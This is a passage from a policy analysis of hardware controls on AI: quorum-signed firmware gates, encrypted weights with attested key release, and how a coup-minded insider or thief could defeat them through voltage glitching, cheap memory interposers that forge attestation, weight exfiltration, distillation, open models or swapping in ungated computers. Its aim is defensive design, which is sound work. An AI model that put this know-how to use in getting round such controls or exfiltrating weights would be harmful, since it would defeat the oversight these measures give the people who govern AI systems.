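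The reply is stronger for data centres, where Petrie's concern is 10,000 or more accelerators. But an attacker might still manage that many if the chip has a single weak check. Suppose the accelerators were as easy to attack as the EPYC processors, and each took four hours to prepare, slightly more than Buhren and Krachenfels needed for one server. Preparing 10,000 would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year. The microcontrollers would cost $300,000 at $30 each, and the main attacker Petrie considers has a billion dollars.

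His off-switch therefore uses thousands of security blocks, each making its own check. If they made their checks at random times, one voltage dip couldn't defeat them all. This is a good defense for future accelerators, but it doesn't help a drone whose only gate is an ordinary boot ROM.

An attack on one device can also lead to an attack on all of them. On the Tegra X1, the predecessor of the chip that Bittner and colleagues attacked, researchers used a physical attack to read the secret ROM code, then found a bug in it that allowed unsigned code to run. A published ROM design like OpenTitan's reduces this danger, because reviewers can already check most of the code that breaking open a chip would reveal.

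A hundred drones are enough for the general if the other 900 stay on the ground and the people in the way are unarmed or unprepared. If each drone takes four hours, ten technicians could prepare a hundred in a working week. The effect of a voltage disturbance normally ends when the machine restarts, but Bittner and colleagues point out that a small implant could repeat the disturbance whenever needed, and the device that Buhren and Krachenfels used fits inside a server case. A 45-minute start-up would be a nuisance in a data centre, but on the morning of a coup the general could allow for it by switching the drones on early.

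A drone's processor might be harder to attack than an old server chip, and breaking the gate on a hundred drones might not be enough for the general if the other 900 could oppose them. Under the air force's rule, three officers from separate commands could authorise those 900 to defend parliament, and the gate would still be useful because the general couldn't override the order by loading new code.

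Because the attacker has to open each machine, the air force can also use physical security to make the attack harder. It could put the drones under seal, have guards from another service watch the hangars, and let the signers' inspectors open a random sample to look for added wires. The general could then no longer count on having a week to alter a hundred drones unnoticed.

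## Theft: signed hardware compared with encrypted weights

Guards and seals protect the drones in the hangars, but a thief who wants only the recognition model could copy it from a contractor's server. Encrypting the weights prevents this, which the gate on the drones can't do, as long as every unencrypted copy of the model stays inside a machine that the thief can't read data from.

### From an encrypted file to a working model

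Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company can run a secret model on somebody else's computers. The design relies on an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory even the operating system and administrators can't read. The hardware can also attest to which program is running inside. Engineers call this approach confidential computing, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends it to GPUs.

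In the paper's design, a single key-management service holds the key. If nine people held shares of it instead, and any five could release it, the process would go as follows.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a random key and destroys the readable copy. The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The owner splits the key into nine shares, gives one to each holder and destroys the original.
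3. An enclave starts on the machine that will run the model. It generates a fresh key pair and sends the holders an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. Each holder checks the report. Five of them encrypt their shares with that public key and send them to the enclave.
5. The enclave combines the shares into the key and decrypts the weights.
6. It sends the weights over an encrypted link to the accelerator, which decrypts them into its own memory and starts computing.

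Readable weights exist before step 1, including throughout training, and again from step 5 until the machine erases them. The last decryption is unavoidable because a GPU needs its code and data in readable form to work on them, as Gu and colleagues explain. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for AI models of this size.

A signing key never needs to exist in one piece, and a gate needs only a public key on the chip. A decryption key, however, has to reach every machine that runs the model. In the small Schnorr example, the signers with shares 10 and 2 had to avoid computing 2 × 10 + 10 × 2, because the answer reveals the key. In step 5, the enclave has to compute that kind of sum to recover the decryption key.

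### Four things to steal

A thief might take the weights file, the chips, the key shares, or control of a machine that is already running the model.

Encryption makes stolen weights useless without the key, whereas a signed-firmware gate does nothing to protect a readable copy. RAND warned in 2024 that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" a model. Encryption therefore has to prevent even one readable copy from leaking for a long time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps an encrypted file until somebody finds a way to open it.

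This makes a broken algorithm worse for encryption than for signatures. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme in 2035 can forge approvals only from then on, and the air force may have replaced the affected chips by that time. Breaking an encryption scheme that year would make readable every file encrypted with it that thieves had copied in the previous decade. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting files, but it doesn't affect the full version. The public-key encryption in step 4 may be the weaker point, because a thief who had recorded those messages could recover the shares if that encryption were later broken. The danger is smaller for a recognition model than for most secrets, since a ten-year-old model is probably not worth much.

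The gate limits the use of stolen chips better than encrypted weights do. Stolen accelerators that need licences stop working when their last licence runs out, which in Petrie's example takes less than eight days of continuous computing. After that, the thief has to break the gate to keep using them. A gate that checks only firmware is much less useful, because stolen chips will run approved code indefinitely. Encrypting one model's weights doesn't disable stolen chips, which will still run any other model the thief has.

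If the stolen machine is a server, switching it off at least erases the key and the readable weights from its memory. A drone that must start without a radio link is harder to protect because it has to carry the decryption key on board, so whoever steals it gets both the encrypted weights and the key. The Jetson flaw that ONEKEY found in 2026 let someone with physical access recover this kind of key.

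A thief with five shares of the signing key can approve any code until the signers revoke the key, and machines that load the revocation are safe again. A thief with five shares of the decryption key also needs the encrypted file, but having both gives the thief permanent access to the readable weights. Changing the key afterwards protects only later versions of the model. If five of the nine holders lose their signing shares, nobody can approve new code, but existing machines keep running. If they lose their decryption shares, no machine that needs a fresh release of the key can start the model. A readable backup of the weights would solve this, but it would be the obvious target for a thief.

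A thief may not need any shares if the quorum exists only as a setting in a key-management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's cloud administrator account and can then decrypt the weights after one edit to the access policy. A signing quorum that exists only as an office rule has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to give the holders real shares.

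For the most dangerous models, the paper follows RAND in recommending a key that is generated inside an enclave and never leaves it. Because no one holds a share of the key, an attacker has no one to bribe, but no one can refuse to release the key either. A designer could restore the quorum by programming the enclave to require five signatures before it uses the key. The encryption scheme would then depend on a signature check, as the firmware gate does.

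Taking over a running machine avoids the encryption, because the weights are already readable in memory. Many servers don't use confidential computing. On those servers, according to *CloakLM* (2026), weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the GPU, and sit in large, continuous blocks that the software reads in a predictable order. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a hostile program gained read and write access to the memory of a GPU it shared with another program. It recovered the other program's secret keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, so a thief would have far more time to copy them.

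A hijacked server can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), checking those answers could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

The gate helps against a hijacker only if it covers every program on the machine, so that the hijacker can't start one that copies memory. Even then, the hijacker could keep using the approved program until its licence expired.

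### Releasing the key only to approved code

The two methods work better together. Suppose a quorum signs the enclave's program, the machine's secure boot blocks anything else, and the key holders release their shares only to a machine whose attestation report lists the hashes of the signed software. The gate then limits what the machine can do with the weights, and encryption keeps the weights off machines without the gate.

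Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept for part of this. A "custodian" owns a model that a "borrower" wants to run on its own premises. The borrower's machine starts an enclave with no model in it. The enclave attests to the custodian's server, and the two agree on a secret key before the custodian sends the model. Before each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has some allowance left. If the custodian switches that server off, every later query fails.

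The demonstration ran a small medical model called COVIDNet on an Intel server processor, without a GPU. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says that the demonstration was too slow to deploy as it stood and that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to allies in this way. The demonstration had a single custodian, but the method allows for several. For example, nine institutions could each run a server, and the enclave could require replies from five of them. Because the enclave must ask for permission before every query, the method suits a data centre but not a drone that flies out of contact.

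For the release rule to work, holders have to stop releasing the key to old programs with known flaws. Otherwise, an attacker can start a retired version and use its flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", and it is the counterpart of reloading old firmware. Holders also have to refuse the key to any enclave running in debug mode, where outsiders can watch what it does. Finally, signers need to know that the program they approve matches the source code they have read. The most reliable check is for several signers to compile the code separately and confirm that the resulting files are identical.

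According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, attested key release should stop the machine's administrators from reading the weights and make a stolen disk useless. It does not protect against flawed software inside the enclave, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, physical attack, or side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the time an operation takes. The operator can also still turn the machine off. Of these weaknesses, splitting the key among nine holders addresses only the compromised key-release administrator.

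Attestation is also incomplete on large machines. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined a server with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, in which the host computer runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs. A customer can verify the GPUs but can't yet get attestation for that software or for the routes it sets up. Encryption on the links limits what a hostile host could learn, but key holders would still be trusting a machine they could only partly check. Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, likewise lists secure links, key management and accelerator memory protection among the problems that still need work.

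Weapon computers have less hardware support for encrypted weights than data-centre servers do. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) considers the H100's confidential mode a poor fit for edge devices (small computers outside data centres), which lack that class of accelerator. The H100 also depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, which turned out to be easier to attack than the H100 itself.

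### Cheap attacks on attestation

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack on newer servers by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's confidential-computing systems and SEV is AMD's.

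| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Protected data from the server |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD machine |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They exploited the fact that these servers always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result, which lets an observer recognise repeats.

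TEE.fail matters most for encrypted weights because the attackers could forge attestation reports for any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes and describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

Chuang and colleagues also defeated the checks behind NVIDIA's confidential mode, without breaking into the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that a customer checks an Intel report on the main processor and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel report and passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They could then pass the checks while running GPU programs with no protection. They weren't trying to steal a model,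 but key holders who relied on those reports would have sent the key to an unprotected machine.

Neither manufacturer has a fix on the way for these servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because its system isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same view, and has indicated that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. Both companies assume that whoever runs the data centre will keep attackers away from the hardware. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but in a coup the person in charge of the building may be the attacker. According to KU Leuven, someone with access to the motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

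Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure. An air force could do this easily, since it knows which machines it owns. The list would stop a foreign thief who forges reports from a computer at home, but it would do little against a general who has the listed machines in his hangars.

None of the three attacks shows a way to get unsigned firmware past a gate, which doesn't rely on attestation reports. But a chip that attests must contain a secret key, so the combined design gives an attacker a key to extract, which a plain gate does not. One extracted key could be enough to obtain the weights, which would then run on any suitable computer.

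Other findings required no soldering. Gu and colleagues intercepted messages between the H100 and its driver and found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents but leaves most of the accompanying data readable, such as pointers that track the message queue. They also scanned the control registers a host computer can reach. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and outsiders don't know what most of these do. Neither result exposed any weights.

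Researchers at TU Dresden found a flaw in one method of tying an attestation report to a network connection. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that the method is unsafe and needs replacing. Without a secure tie, key holders could check a genuine report from one machine and send the key to another. Van Lare, who works for a company that sells confidential computing, argues that the flaw doesn't harm the hardware's root of trust. That seems right, but TEE.fail is a separate problem.

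### Failures that defeat both layers

Weight encryption and a signed-firmware gate on the same chip overlap a good deal, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent protections against theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts secure boot and confidential computing together as one of its six largely independent layers of verification.

A flaw in the boot ROM can defeat both signed hardware and encrypted weights, as in Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's EPYC processors. On a drone that combines the two, such an attack would let the attacker run unapproved code and receive the key to the weights. A flaw in the approved program is just as bad. The program carries the quorum's signature and its attestation report is accurate, so an attacker who exploits the flaw gets readable weights on a machine that has passed every check.

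The manufacturer is another shared dependency, since both the gate and the attestation reports on the H100 depend on NVIDIA. If somebody corrupted or coerced the right people there, harmful firmware could pass the gate and look correct in the report. The quorum can also be a shared weakness. If the same nine people hold the signing shares and the decryption shares, the general has to win over only five of them to both sign firmware and decrypt the weights.

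Some of this is avoidable. Different people can hold the two sets of shares, and the two layers can use different algorithms so that one mathematical discovery doesn't defeat both. A second chip from another manufacturer could check the first one's firmware, as the separate controller does on some H100 cards. A flaw in the approved program is much harder to protect against, because that program has to handle readable weights to work.

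### The insider who may already run the model

A general who commands the drones or patrol robots doesn't need to steal anything for uses the signers have approved, such as pushing back a crowd, because the machines already run the model for him. Encrypting the weights makes no difference to these uses, though licences or mission approval still would.

But an insider often wants more than the approved uses. The general might want the recognition model to work with a control program that ignores the three-officer rule. His gated drones won't run that program. He could try machines that have no gate, but he would need a readable copy of the weights, and if they are encrypted he would have to steal one. If the gate is the only protection, his technicians could copy the file.

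The same applies to changing the model. An executive at an AI company can query a language model as much as the approved program allows, but needs readable weights or an approved training program to train away its refusal to help with a coup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities should have no direct access to its weights, from initial training onward. That would restrain an executive far more than ordinary encryption, which lets the company decrypt its own weights whenever it likes.

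Mithril Security's demonstration directly tests the claim, because the borrower is a lawful user who owns the machine and has permission to run the model. The borrower still can't exceed the allowance or keep using the model after the custodian withdraws. So encryption can restrain an insider, provided that the holders release the key repeatedly.

The air force could try this by having drones request the key at their base before each flight. The key and the weights would stay in memory while the drone flew out of contact, and the approved program would erase them on landing. If five of the nine holders refused during a coup, the parked drones would have no recognition model. Much like a short licence, this arrangement would ground the whole fleet if communications failed. A drone whose computer restarted in flight would also lose its model until it returned to base.

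It also depends on the gate. If the general's technicians could load their own program, they would have it save the weights instead of erasing them, and one legitimate release would be enough. With the gate in place, they would have to break into a drone while it held the key, and they have the drones, tools and plenty of time to practise. Weights copied from that drone would then work in any number of ungated machines. The general might not even bother to steal them, because a recognition model with a few million weights is small enough for his technicians to train a substitute.

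## Rebuilding: training or writing a substitute system

If the general's technicians rebuild the recognition capability without the protected weights, they never have to ask the nine holders for a key. They could train a model from scratch, train one to imitate the protected model's answers, adapt a model whose weights are public, or write conventional software that does the job without a trained model.

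The argument that a hardware gate copes with rebuilding better than encryption does has four steps.

1. Encryption protects one particular set of numbers.
2. A different set of numbers, or an ordinary program, can do the same job.
3. Encryption therefore only delays somebody who can make or download a substitute.
4. A gate checks whatever the machine loads, so it blocks the substitute too, as long as the machine has a gate and the gate checks models as well as firmware.

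The length of the delay depends on the model. It is probably months for the most capable language models, but it could be one night for a drone's recognition model.

### Downloading and adapting a public model

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail closed ones by finding, for each open model, the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

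Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry estimates six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and estimates four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private tests may be the fairer measure, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so an insider at one of those companies could have a longer lead over people who download open models.

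A lead of this size protects against some plots much better than others. Someone trying to out-hack a government needs a better model than its defenders have, and a downloaded model will usually be worse than the ones the defenders can rent. A general who wants a model to schedule fuel and assign patrols during a coup needs only a certain level of ability, so encrypting the closed models no longer hinders him once an open model reaches that level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. A later ban wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

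A downloaded model is also a good starting point for a more specialised one. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage that improves an existing model on chosen tasks. Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. On the company's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Someone else could use the same method to make a public model better at military planning, or to train away its refusal to help with a coup.

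### Training from scratch

Companies outside the leading AI developers can now train large models. The South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model with 688 billion weights that is competitive with strong open models. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a planned training budget of about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, or roughly 860,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $4.3 million. The company also relied on stronger open models to generate some of the training data.

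The final training run is only part of the cost, because developers first spend heavily on experiments and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If SK Telecom's share fell in the same range, its total R&D compute spending would be about $19 million to $45 million. Petrie's main attacker, who has a billion dollars, could easily afford that.

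Matching the newest closed models costs far more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But reaching a given level of ability tends to get cheaper. SK Telecom's model outperformed its predecessor after training on less data, and Moonshot reports on its Kimi site that K3 has about 2.5 times the training efficiency of K2, an earlier model.

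Detailed training instructions are also becoming public. When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Three months later, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six language models (*K2-Horizon*, 2026) with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code and the training logs. Anyone who follows these instructions can avoid many failed experiments but still needs the chips.

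### Imitating a model's answers

Someone can imitate a model by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training another model to give similar ones. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because the model's answers must be readable to be useful. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

It is hard to tell how much effort this saved MiniMax. A company that learns from its rivals should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share of its computing on final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but it drops to about 12% without the company's Hailuo models. Z.ai's share was not much higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

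A company can slow the copying of its model by limiting each customer's queries. The general's technicians have an easier task because they have the drones and can use them to label images all day. They could show the cameras pictures of vehicles, record the approved model's labels, and train their own model on the results.

### One model for a data centre and one for a drone

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

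*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 375 billion weights but uses only 23.6 billion of them per token. Its main training stage covered 15.1 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A GPU of the H100's generation can do up to 989 trillion operations a second, and Denain and Wu assume that large training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that. At 25%, the job takes 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 1,000 GPUs for 100 days.

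The computation needed to train a recognition model depends on the number of images and the operations required for each one. Suppose processing an image takes 10 billion operations, training on it takes three times as many, and the technicians go through 100,000 images 100 times each. The total is 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one seven-millionth of the language model's total. A gaming graphics card that sustained 10 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over eight hours. Starting from a public recognition model would probably take less computation.

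| | Language model that plans operations | Recognition model that steers a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Largest *K2-Horizon* model | Model with 5 million weights |
| Size of the file | 758 gigabytes | About 10 megabytes |
| Training from scratch | 1,000 data-centre GPUs for about 100 days | One gaming card for about eight hours |
| Running it | One server with eight GPUs | The drone's own computer |

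The language model needs a thousand GPUs to train but only eight to run, since eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fill 40 H200s. A gate that blocked only large training runs would miss someone who downloads either model and runs it. Requiring a licence for every data-centre accelerator could catch that person too, if the signers knew what each licence was for.

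Neither kind of gate on data-centre accelerators would affect the drone's recognition model, because the technicians can train it on a gaming card. Proposals for governing AI chips mostly allow for this. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain available, and suggest exempting consumer GPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. These limits are reasonable for reports about the most powerful models, but a regulator would have to license ordinary gaming PCs to catch the drone's model.

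Training data may be harder to get than chips. Pictures of people and cars are easy to find, but a model that recognises a particular enemy radar might need classified recordings. The air force can restrict access to those recordings, which would slow down an outsider more than a general who already has access to the archive. The general may also accept a less accurate model than the air force would, if he doesn't care who gets hit by mistake.

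### What signers would have to inspect

For large models, gating training as well as use is at least possible. Accelerators could block a big training run until a quorum had signed it, as the flexHEG reports propose. The signers would need to check that the run matched its description and that nobody had started another in secret.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner of the chips keeps a register of what each one has done. Inspectors repeat some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The owner then has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 GPUs for 100 days and inspectors confirm 95% of the GPU-hours. The remaining 120,000 GPU-hours would cover a twentieth of the large training run in the table, or be enough to train the smallest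 *K2-Horizon* model, with 0.9 billion weights, four times.

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only part of it. The K2-Horizon team saved a copy of its largest model about every 250 steps during a run of 450,000 steps. With one saved copy, the data and the code, an inspector could repeat the next 250 steps and see whether the result matched the next copy. By the same estimate as before, that would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. But the team deleted most of these copies as it went, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, so signers would have to require owners to keep more. A dishonest owner might also design code and data to fool such a test, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting this as an open research problem.

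A simpler option is to slow the connections between chips. When many GPUs train one model, they have to combine the corrections each calculates for the weights. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a full set of corrections is roughly 750 gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still send out text, which takes only a few bytes per word. But if the outside link carried one gigabyte a second, exchanging corrections at each of 450,000 steps would take nearly 11 years.

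This limit needs no access to the owner's code, which makes it easier for rivals to accept. Its weakness is distributed training, in which separate groups of chips train one model over slow links. If the groups could exchange corrections only once every hundred steps without harming the model, the 11 years would shrink to 39 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

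Limits on size also miss most adaptation. The K2-Horizon team completed all the post-training of its largest model in only 13.3 days. Part of that work was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is similar to ordinary use of the model. A group of chips with a slow outside link could do much of it.

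Signers would have to look at the starting weights, the data, the code and the tests that decide which answers count as good, as well as the amount of computing, to recognise a forbidden run. The run's purpose would show mainly in the data and the tests, but a run that rewards plans for moving troops through a capital might serve a coup or a disaster-relief exercise. Signers couldn't read 21.6 terabytes of training data, so they would have to rely on samples and automated searches. It may be easier to let the training go ahead, test the finished model, and then decide whether any gated machine may run it.

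### When the gate stops the substitute

A gated drone whose approved program checks the model's hash will not run the technicians' new recognition model, whether they trained it themselves, built it by imitating the old one, or downloaded it. The drone will not run conventional targeting software either, because that code is unsigned.

The distinction between code and data isn't always clear, though. An approved program might read a mission script, or let technicians set the size, shape and temperature of the objects it should look for. The general could change those settings and get a different weapon without a new program or model. This is another reason to include the settings in the list that the quorum signs, or to have the program accept only a narrow range of them.

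Checking models is harder in a data centre because many customers use the same accelerators for different work. If the signers had to approve every model, they would face a long queue of harmless ones. A general-purpose model they approved could also be the substitute itself. The interior ministry might get approval to run K3.1 Pro for its paperwork and then ask it to plan the operation against parliament. To prevent this, the signers would have to limit how the ministry uses the model, for example by having the approved program refuse certain requests.

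The gate must also be on the machine that runs the substitute. That is easier to arrange for a model that fills 40 data-centre GPUs than for one that fits on a phone. The drone's recognition model is about 1/200 the file size of the smallest *K2-Horizon* model, which is itself meant for phones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is stored on the phone. The general's technicians could run their recognition model on similar hardware, but they would still need an aircraft that accepts its commands.

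## Replacing the hardware: when an ungated computer will do

The general already has a thousand aircraft that accept commands, because the air force put him in charge of them. Each carries a gated computer that won't run his technicians' program, but the technicians can take it out, connect an ungated one to the camera and motors, and load whatever they like.

A gate affects only the machine that contains it, which is probably the most serious objection to relying on one. More signers or a better boot ROM wouldn't help, because the technicians can leave the gate intact and replace the computer that contains it with an ungated one.

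Swapping the computer doesn't weaken the encryption on the weights, because the key holders can refuse to send the key to a machine without a gate. But if the technicians have an unencrypted copy of the weights, or have trained a substitute model, the new computer will run either one. The general then needs only a suitable computer, and how hard that is to get depends on whether the model is meant to run in a data centre or on a drone.

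### Accelerators already sold

No quorum controls the accelerators that data centres run today. NVIDIA alone signs the firmware for its chips. An update might add Petrie's 2024 licensing design to some of these chips, but their owners could decline the update.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that the world's existing stock is about 22 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip's peak speed with an H100's. It estimates that 660,000 of them would be roughly 3% of the total. The 10,000 chips at which Petrie's concern begins are less than 0.05% of that stock.

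New accelerators would be easier to gate because few companies design them, but many more sell them. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Someone could divert the chip at each sale.

Smuggling to China shows how hard it is to keep chips from a determined buyer. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates 466,000, equivalent to about 660,000 H100s because many were newer models.

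Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median is about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, and its median is about 700,000.

Neither estimate is very solid. The first assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, there is at least direct evidence of a market, since CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese shopping sites. But the uncertainty hardly matters here, because even the low end of Epoch AI's 90% range, 290,000, is 29 times Petrie's threshold.

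Smaller sellers matter too. A Wall Street Journal investigation, recounted by Epoch AI, found more than 70 distributors in China, many with dozens of chips for sale. A few dozen chips are nearly useless for training a large model, but 40 H200s can run K3.1 Pro.

Some sales are legal in the exporting country. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), an Indian pharmaceutical company legally exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months under India's trade rules, and 998 of them contained H100s. If each of those 998 servers held eight GPUs, as is common, the company delivered almost 8,000, not far short of Petrie's threshold. The US government can also loosen its restrictions. In December 2025 it announced plans to approve sales of H200s to China, as McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

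A state with its own chip industry can make AI chips without the gate. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B accelerators in 2024, when about a million NVIDIA GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei was then relying on stockpiled silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stockpile would run out, but that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to take over. Chinese chips may remain worse than NVIDIA's for some time, but a government that only wants to run a model can use more of them.

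### Counting the old chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing accelerators, based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the chips were still there and not part of an undeclared cluster. Some chips could go back to a factory to be retrofitted with the flexHEG mechanism. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering chip factories and some of the machines used in them, to stop anyone from secretly starting a new ungated production line.

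They expect the census to find most of the chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority in large data centres. They would set a low threshold for registration, since a register is cheap to keep and would allow stricter rules later if small clusters turned out to be dangerous. But they concede that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could stop a chip-making country from abandoning the gate, so other countries would have to notice and respond.

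This seems adequate for its purpose, which is to govern the most powerful models. A secret project that needed 100,000 chips would leave a large gap in the register, but one that needed 40 might go unnoticed, because chips break and records contain mistakes. Aarne and Petrie rely on encryption for these small users, arguing that people with a few ungated chips are unlikely to have the weights of a powerful model to run on them. The argument is much weaker if an open model a few months behind the best closed one is good enough for the job.

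### The computer in a Russian drone

Weapon computers are much cheaper and easier to get. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer is a Chinese-made Leetop A203 built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.

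Later that month the agency found another Jetson Orin in a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had shot down. The module compares images from an infrared camera with stored models of targets, according to Khrystoforov's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. In August 2026 the agency announced that it had found one in a cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module may indicate the use of AI. TechSpot reports that investigators dated this module to March 2025, three years after the full-scale invasion began.

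In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched Ukraine's public database of recovered parts that November and found NVIDIA components in seven types of Russian weapon. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports on an eighth type, the Molniya drone. On 6 July, a Molniya with an unencrypted Jetson Orin chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to the article. The lack of encryption suggests that its makers weren't relying on keeping the software secret.

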